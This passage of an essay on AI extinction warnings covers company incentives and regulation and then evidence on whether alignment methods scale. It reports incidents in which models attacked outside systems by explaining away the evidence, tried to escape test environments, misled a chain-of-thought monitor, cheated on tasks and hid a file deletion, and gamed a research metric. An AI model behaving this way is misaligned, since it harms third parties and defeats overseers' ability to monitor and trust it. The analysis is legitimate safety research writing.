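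The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median estimate of a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Those futures could differ in many ways besides speed, and neither estimate is about a particular company. But suppose speed accounts for the whole gap, and Anthropic's existence has moved the world a tenth of the way from slow progress to rapid. That would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk, and the company's safety work would have to remove more than that for its existence to lower the risk overall.

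Researchers could obtain some of the missing evidence by studying whether rivals brought releases forward in response to Anthropic's models, which of its safety methods other companies adopted, and whether those methods prevented failures. These studies would not yield a precise probability of extinction, but they would be better than asking people to trust the company's assessment of itself.

Hubinger has at least asked for criticism. Posting on the forum LessWrong as evhub, he invited people to say what Anthropic should do differently, because his team's job included finding where the company might be making safety mistakes. In a footnote, he said people were welcome to answer "Anthropic should just shut down", but that he had heard this before, so it wasn't very useful to him. His reaction is understandable, since he must have read that answer many times, but whether Anthropic should exist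 is also the most important question such a team could examine.

Until someone produces a convincing comparison, neither side can prove its case with numbers. Closing a careful company might also be dangerous, as a defender could point out, and that gives Anthropic's critics reason to think hard about what would happen afterward. But the company owes the people it endangers better evidence than they owe it, because its own senior staff say that what it is doing could kill everybody, and those people never agreed to it.

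### When every company has the same excuse

Anthropic can say that it has to keep building because OpenAI will, and OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI can make the same excuse, and each company that keeps building lets the others point to it as their reason to continue.

These positions can be consistent. In the invented example, the risk rises from 10% to 12% if one careful company leaves and falls to 3% if all the companies slow down together. Both statements could be true of several companies at once. Fishing crews can be in the same position. Each captain can correctly say that staying in port would save very few fish because the other boats would catch them, but if every crew goes out, there will soon be no fish left.

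The fact that every company can give this reply doesn't refute the claim that others would build anyway, but it weakens the claim that a careful company lowers the total risk. Not every company can lower the risk, because some must be less careful than average, and the world would probably be safer without the least careful one. That company's chief executive is unlikely to know that it is the least careful. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which made it easier to justify pressing on. If every company thinks too well of itself and too badly of its rivals, all of them will keep building for reasons that are sound for only a few.

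The excuse is also weakest for the company in the lead, because a company three months ahead can spend three months on safety before anyone overtakes it. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in front that September. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz had made a related complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei's January essay essentially affirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei changed his position on speed later that year, but he still thinks a full pause is infeasible.

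If no company can safely slow down alone, someone must be able to set rules that bind all of them. Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult for companies and would need government support. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because rules change what is profitable for companies.

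Governments have more power over AI development than talk of an unstoppable race suggests. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the White House used national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. A government that can do that can presumably also set conditions for training the next model. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place for AI safety the same week Coxon resigned.

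But governments can make the companies' excuse too. When Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, he was making the same argument Anthropic makes about OpenAI, and a Chinese official could make it about America. No higher authority can impose a rule on countries, so they would have to agree on one and check that the others kept to it. That is difficult and may fail, but a government that cites China's behaviour as its reason for not slowing down takes on the same duty as the companies, to try seriously for an agreement before concluding that one is impossible.

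Companies are still responsible for their decisions, even though governments are responsible too. A company that says it would stop if its competitors had to should campaign for a rule that stops them all, and it shouldn't pay lobbyists to block one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused AI companies of something similar, saying that tech firms have often asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that the lack of such a reporting policy was "the big issue". A company can reasonably oppose a badly written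 law, but it can't use the lack of rules on its competitors to justify continuing if it helps to defeat those rules.

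## The view that the warnings serve the companies' interests

The charge of recklessness assumes that the developers mean what they say. Many critics doubt that they do, or think their sincerity hardly matters, because talk of extinction is good for business. Some see it as advertising, and others as an attempt to get rules that would suit the companies issuing the warnings.

### Extinction as advertising

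Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, and the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

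Gebru has since explained in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) why the same people promise utopia and threaten apocalypse. She says their "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and disaster if anyone else does. On this reading, each warning is also a reason to give money and power to the person issuing it. Gebru links the 2026 wave of warnings to the companies' planned share sales and the defence contracts they want.

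She also thinks the warnings distract from the systems' faults. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", when the discussion should be about "faulty, unreliable systems". She has a point. Customers who hear that a chatbot invents court cases ask whether it works, but they take that for granted if they hear it might end the world. The media scholar Michael Serazio makes the same point about office software in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

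Richard Seymour likewise accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour also argues that the danger is a fantasy. A language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, he says, and researchers who describe its behaviour as though it had goals end up treating those goals as real causes. His warning about loose language is fair, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system without goals can still do harm. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers whether or not they had goals of their own.

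By 2026 the accusation was known as "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as Anthropic "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" right after his company unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it, and that Altman, a competitor, called this "fear-based marketing".

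Warnings about jobs are probably better advertising than warnings about extinction. An employer who hears that AI will replace half the staff has a reason to buy it, but a warning about extinction gives no such reason. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, thought in April that executives had moved from extinction to jobs for a similar reason, since fear was "the ultimate sales pitch". If so, it is odd that warnings about extinction had returned by September.

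The best evidence of actual exaggeration is a famous older story about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In the story, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve an online test meant to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that people had prompted the model and intervened along the way, and that OpenAI left this out of the system card, the document describing the model's training and failures. The omission made GPT-4 sound scarier and more capable, and people still repeat the story.

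There is less evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that disaster stories impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. But by September, three years of warnings about extinction had not stopped people from worrying about such harms. Axios noted that month that the public backlash had so far centred on things like lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

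### Rules that would suit the leaders

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

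The economics behind this view are sound. Suppose a new law requires audits costing $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on the audits, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company could sincerely call the law a burden and still gain an advantage over the start-up.

Sacks made a more specific case in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for restraint. He told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objected to two things they wanted in return. They wanted relief from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", as he put it, and an approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that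 makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He was right to be suspicious of both. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, even if their reason is a good one, and a company with government approval for its model has a useful defence when somebody sues.

Sacks was less convincing when he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). For that to be true, Anthropic would have had to arrange a statement that it was not acting responsibly, weeks before selling its shares.

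Anthropic rejected the original accusation. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. California's frontier AI act supports Anthropic better than Clark's reply does, because it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so mostly spares the start-ups Sacks was defending. OpenAI has also lobbied against mandatory audits, which it would have little reason to do if they were a good way to crush small rivals.

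Amodei's more recent proposals are easier to criticise on these grounds because Anthropic was in the lead when he made them. A rule that limited how fast every company could advance would let a company with a three-month lead keep it, while a fixed ceiling on capability would let its rivals catch up. The kind of limit Anthropic supports once a bill is published would therefore help show whether self-interest is behind the proposals.

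Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, but her charge is almost the opposite of Sacks's. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, whereas Gebru told Democracy Now! that the companies want "self-policing" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Both would rather rely on ordinary liability than on a special regime that the companies helped design. Legislators should probably take this worry seriously, since two people who agree on so little share it.

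### How to tell whether a warning is sincere

Nobody can read an executive's mind, so the evidence has to come from behaviour that would be unlikely in someone who was only selling.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of whether they are sincere or meant as publicity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September, and its chief scientist published his warning about scaling that Sunday. Two days later, Axios reports, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. This sequence looks like a publicity campaign, but developers who were honestly frightened by a new model would also speak up around its launch, because they see it weeks before the public does.

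The leaders' statements from before they had anything to sell are more informative. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise more money. So Amodei had hoped for coordination years before he called for it in September 2026, and did not think it up for the share sale.

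Gebru gave a similar example. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that only AI could kill every human.

Altman's warning from the same year is weaker evidence, because he helped found OpenAI soon afterwards. As Seymour points out, fears of this kind were part of the case for starting the company, and a warning can attract money before there is any product. The story of AI destroying humanity is older than these companies, though, and some of their founders started them because they believed it, so it is hard to agree with Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story.

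Old statements show only what someone believed at the time. Amodei could have lost his fear since 2013 and kept giving the same warnings, though nothing in his record suggests that he has.

It is harder to say whether the warnings have hurt the companies, though they have probably lost them some goodwill. Gallup found that only 22% of Gen Z were excited about AI, and Anthropic's warnings turned the president's AI adviser against the company. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) treats Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as a marketing mistake, and airlines don't discuss crashes to sell tickets. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly, but nobody knows whether they would have paid more or less if the company had kept quiet. Warnings could also hurt the industry but help Anthropic, if frightened customers choose the company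 that seems most careful.

The staff who left make a stronger case, because some were prepared to lose money. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to lose his OpenAI equity. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety had usually stayed for years, and they presumably kept their shares.

People who never worked for these companies are worried too. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. This pattern would be strange if fear were mainly a way to raise a company's value.

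Some journalists were unimpressed by Coxon for a different reason. Fortune quotes Taylor Lorenz accusing him of "vagueposting" and Ian Krietzberg saying that he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Both complaints are fair, and they limit what his posts can prove about how Anthropic behaves, but they don't make it less likely that he meant what he wrote.

Anthropic was more guarded about extinction in its prospectus than its own researchers were elsewhere, although the strongest warnings would belong there if they helped sell shares. Lawyers may be the reason, but Coxon describes similar caution in the press. In a post that Zeteo reproduces, he writes that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. He is one witness, but he describes the opposite of a sales pitch, which would have executives sound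 more frightened in public than among colleagues.

Gebru's theory can explain some of this, perhaps too easily. She told Duran that the approaching share sales explained the rhetoric, but also that the companies were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to go public. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview appeared. If the warnings serve a company's interests whether or not it sells shares, no decision about selling shares could be evidence against the theory.

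This evidence makes it very unlikely that the leaders invented their fear, but it is much less informative about whether they exaggerate what their products can do.

### What insincerity would change

Suppose that Amodei privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. The charge of knowing recklessness would then fail, because he would not believe that he was endangering anyone, though he might still be careless if he had no good reason to feel so safe. But the main accusation would be that he had advertised a danger he didn't believe in, deceiving the public and anyone who bought shares because the technology sounded so powerful. This would be the reverse of the tobacco case, in which cigarette makers denied a danger they knew about.

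A critic therefore can't make both accusations about the same person and the same statement. If Amodei made the danger up, he did not knowingly gamble with people's lives. But critics can apply the accusations to different people or different statements. Hubinger could be sincere while a marketing department makes use of him, and an executive could honestly fear superintelligence while overselling this year's model. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears in public, they would be closer to concealing the danger than to exaggerating it.

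If the leaders do believe their warnings, profiting from them doesn't make the warnings false. Smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. But AI companies, unlike smoke alarm companies, also help create the danger they warn about. Leaders who sincerely believe their warnings can therefore still be accused of recklessness, and profiting from the warnings makes that recklessness look worse.

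Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* quotes Cal Newport, who accuses the companies of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause "while acting helpless to do anything". His complaint fits the admissions about alignment better than the claim that the warnings are a hoax, because a company can do what he describes and be completely sincere.

A speaker's motives matter most when the public has to take their word for something. Nobody else can check how Amodei arrived at 25%, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by saying it. But anyone with a small model and some volunteers can test the claim that RLHF fails when raters can't judge the work. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, students approved many wrong programs, and that result doesn't depend on whether AI executives are honest.

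## Whether current alignment methods still fall short

Within six months of OpenAI publishing its admission that current alignment methods would not scale, the company's superalignment team tested it. The team could not observe people supervising a superintelligence, so it had a small AI model supervise a much larger one.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on the correct answers to a task so that it could stand in for a human supervisor. The small model then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained a strong model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to measure how well it could perform with perfect supervision. A strong model that merely imitated its supervisor would learn the mistakes too. The researchers hoped that the strong model had already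 learned to do the task in its earlier training, and that training it on even poor labels would draw out that ability.

They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

performance gap recovered = (supervised strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the supervisor's labels. The strong model has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or half the gap. Recovering 0% would mean it did no better than its supervisor, and recovering 100% would mean the bad labels did no harm.

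| Task | Gap recovered by training on the weak labels | Effect of the improvements they tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest model |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Better when they went up through models of intermediate size |
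| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Still far from the ceiling |

RLHF depends on the third task, because the reward model performs it. If the gap were ten percentage points, the strong model would typically have gained one point. Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

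The large improvement on language questions came from rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. That makes sense when the strong model's answers are more accurate. It is riskier for values, because a model with bad values would learn to favor them over human corrections.

The chess results improved when each model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained the next. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on a similar step-by-step process. In early trials, however, this method helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

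The experiment was also easier than the real problem in at least two ways. The strong models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but nobody has written down how to do superhuman work. A superintelligence would also probably know very well how people judge things, so it could easily learn to tell them what they want to hear, whereas GPT-4 had less reason to know how a tiny language model makes mistakes.

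Later work has not removed the difficulty. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several ways of improving the results and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from the confidence method. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others, compiled by different people using different methods. Gains on the familiar collection often shrank or vanished on the others. In one case the strong model recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on familiar data, but did slightly worse than its weak supervisor on unfamiliar data. Percentages this large arise when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's performance, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

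Their own remedy stops the strong model's internal workings from drifting too far during training. It came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one strong model trained with it still performed worse than its weak supervisor on unfamiliar data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reached a related conclusion about reasoning problems. When data was scarce or rewards were unreliable, a model's success depended heavily on what it had learned before reinforcement learning started. Some models memorised answers and gave reasoning that did not support them. If the same is true of values, weak supervision can draw out good values that a model already has, but it may do little to instil them in a model that lacks them.

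### How the methods of 2026 fail

OpenAI's admission was about the methods used in 2023, and developers have since added others. Jakub Pachocki's September 2026 essay is the clearest account of how the newer methods fall short.

Pachocki attributes the difficulty to generalisation, which is how a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. A child who learns not to steal from shops rarely needs a separate lesson about museums, but developers can't assume the same of a model, because it came about by a very different process. Pachocki writes that his field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and probably won't get one soon without help from stronger AI. This affects value alignment more than goal alignment. A developer can check whether a coding agent finished its task, but the agent's principles also have to hold in situations nobody thought to test and when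 it believes nobody is watching.

He describes two main approaches to training. One is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to do tasks. He called this method brittle after the Hugging Face incident. Its success depends on which situations the training covers. In other settings, OpenAI had taught its agents values that should have ruled out what they did in that incident.

The other approach builds on what the model learned from human writing. Developers can add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better behaviour it has read about. Later training can undo this, because a model rewarded for achieving very hard objectives may learn to twist its principled-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

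Pachocki thought that recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example. He didn't name the model, but Anthropic described the same pattern in its own model that month.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's September assessment covers the four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In July, the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now thinks it should not have taken those statements at face value.

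The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the outside systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise real systems when shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, in that it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

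The configuration mistake can't explain everything that happened that summer. Agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the evaluators had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for that test.

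Anthropic found no sign that its models were coordinating or hiding evidence. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as severe. This suggests such behaviour is rare, although Claude itself reviewed the records that the first search flagged.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees preferred the version without them, so it released that one. Anthropic's alignment tests showed only a slight difference between the two, no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

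A known method could have reduced the problem, and the tests available at the time gave little warning of what would happen without it. Anthropic expects that current training can fix the specific failures it found, but it calls robust alignment "an unsolved technical challenge" for "the extremely powerful models of the future". OpenAI said something similar in 2023, though Anthropic was now writing with evidence from real incidents.

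### Reading the model's reasoning

If nobody can predict how a model will generalise, developers have to watch what it does. Pachocki considers their ability to check alignment arguably more important right now than the alignment techniques. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims.

Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tries to reward only the result and leave the reasoning alone, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. If developers punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

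Pachocki says the company can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training pressure can reach the reasoning as well.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Models can do more without writing anything down, so a monitor sees a smaller share of the thinking.

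Anthropic's assessment describes another problem, which would remain even if all the reasoning were visible. When the company ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had misled the monitor as well. The same monitor caught another of the incidents only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it. Written reasoning can therefore make bad behaviour easier or harder for a monitor to catch, and a developer doesn't know in advance which will happen.

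Anthropic's new system for blocking such actions as they happen would have done better, since it caught them reliably in tests. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that look directly at a model's internal activity, and he doesn't consider the difficulties insurmountable.

Pachocki's warning that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer follows from the combination of unreliable alignment and poor monitoring. A company with unreliable alignment could manage for a while with excellent monitoring, and poor monitoring would matter less if alignment were dependable. He relies partly on internal results that outsiders can't examine, but Anthropic's findings about its own models and monitors support his view.

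### Newer models behave better

Most available measurements show progress between generations of models. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic tested newer models in situations resembling its incidents.

| Test | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra had about half as many |
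| Anthropic: severely harmful action in a recreated incident | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Anthropic: attempts to get out of the test environment | Claude Mythos 5: 59% | Opus 5: 15%. Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Anthropic: average score for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 | Claude Mythos 5: about 4 | Opus 5: about 1.7. Mythos 5.1: about 1.6 |

The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

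The security company Gray Swan has compared models from different developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

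Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than endangering humanity, but this kind of cheating may be a warning sign of more dangerous behavior. Anthropic tested its models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. None of the released models carried out the attack, but a version that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. A low cheating rate is therefore also encouraging about the risk of more serious misbehavior.

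Current alignment test results are still weak evidence about superintelligence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor can miss some cheating. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. All these tests also use work that people or other AIs can still judge, whereas the 2023 admission was about work that they can't.

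The number of tests also limits what a perfect record can show. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, by the usual rule of thumb. Passing all of 54,000 tasks would show a rate below about 1 in 18,000, and only for tasks like those. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Stuart Russell says AI systems need to become "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

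### Why some researchers think the problem is nearly solved

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He thinks current strategies will be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Transformer reports their reasons.

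In the 2010s, many researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing programs did, and nobody knew how to teach human values to such a system. Language models start from human writing instead, and Garriga-Alonso says they come to understand human values "fairly innately" as a result. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic largely agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he says he would probably choose what an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want.

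Garriga-Alonso's other main argument is that developers can recover from failures. He expects models to improve smoothly and at great expense, so no single new model will suddenly be strong enough to take over, and researchers can learn from each mistake. The incidents in the summer of 2026 partly support him, since they did limited damage and Anthropic used its own to find a mistake in its training and write better tests. But researchers can learn only from failures they notice, and Anthropic found one of its four incidents months after it happened.

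Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with very alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter, which would make alignment easier. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher draws the opposite lesson from the agents that sacrificed themselves for their group. Nobody intended to train that behaviour, and the researcher doubts that a model with such unintended goals would stay within bounds once people could no longer constrain it. Carlsmith and the researcher could both be right about the models' motivations, but they disagree about whether safe behaviour would continue in a situation that developers couldn't safely test beforehand. This is again Pachocki's problem of generalisation.

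Even the more hopeful researchers tend to be less hopeful about superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Hubinger agrees that this is the crucial untested case. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple also gave their opinions before the incidents of 2026.

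### Having AI do the research

Pachocki and many others hope that AI will do much of the remaining alignment research. The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which repeated the weak-to-strong experiment. Two human researchers spent seven days improving on earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

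The copies' best method also worked on two kinds of task they hadn't seen, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this trial may have been too simple, since it tested only one idea, but also notes that the copies tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had.

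Some of them cheated too. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. They could do so because they understood the work and the problem had a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic expects the hard part of the research to shift from having ideas to checking them, and warns that AI might eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

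At that point people would again be relying on work they couldn't judge. The *Personal Statement* expresses the fear that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice about alignment. Automation could still help greatly before then, especially with problems whose answers people can check.

### What would show that the admission is out of date

None of this work overturns the 2023 admission, and the leading companies repeated it in their statements of September 2026. But critics shouldn't accuse anyone on the basis of a claim that no evidence could count against. The *Personal Statement* comes close to turning the admission into such a claim, because it predicts that future models will seem aligned in tests whether or not they are.

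Nobody can safely test the claim on a superintelligence, but researchers can now test the reason behind it, which is that people can't train a system well if they can't judge its work. They could train a frontier model using only supervisors far less capable than it is, and keep the correct answers from everyone developing the method. The admission would be in serious doubt if the model came close to the best performance it is capable of, both at predicting people's considered preferences and at reporting honestly on its own work, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. The result would also have to hold as the gap between supervisor and model widened. A method that gets 95% of the way to that performance today but does worse with each larger model would support the admission.

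Models that behave well under weak supervision could still be pretending, so a second test would need to work even if the models know they are being watched. One team could secretly give some models harmful aims, then ask a separate team of auditors to identify them. The first team would know the right answers, so it could check the auditors' results however convincingly the models behaved. If the auditors identified nearly all the models with harmful aims without relying on the models' written reasoning, developers could claim much more credibly than now that they can verify alignment. Planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so the auditors would also need a good record with real failures. Before each release, a company could also publish a forecast of how its model will misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, and how often. Accurate forecasts over several generations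 of models would be strong evidence. Anthropic's earlier audits did not anticipate the 2026 incidents.

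## Whether the companies have acted on what they admitted

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and more than three years before the team's deadline. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company the same week.

Leike explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

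The complaint about computing power was awkward for OpenAI, which had promised 20% of its supply to this problem. A few days later, Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never come close to giving it 20%, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, describes the commitment as "evaporating".

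OpenAI could argue that it still had until 2027 to deliver, because the pledge covered four years and didn't say how much compute was due each year. It may also have since spent the promised amount on alignment in other teams. OpenAI now has much more compute, so keeping the pledge should take only a small share of it, and the company could easily publish figures to show that it had done so.

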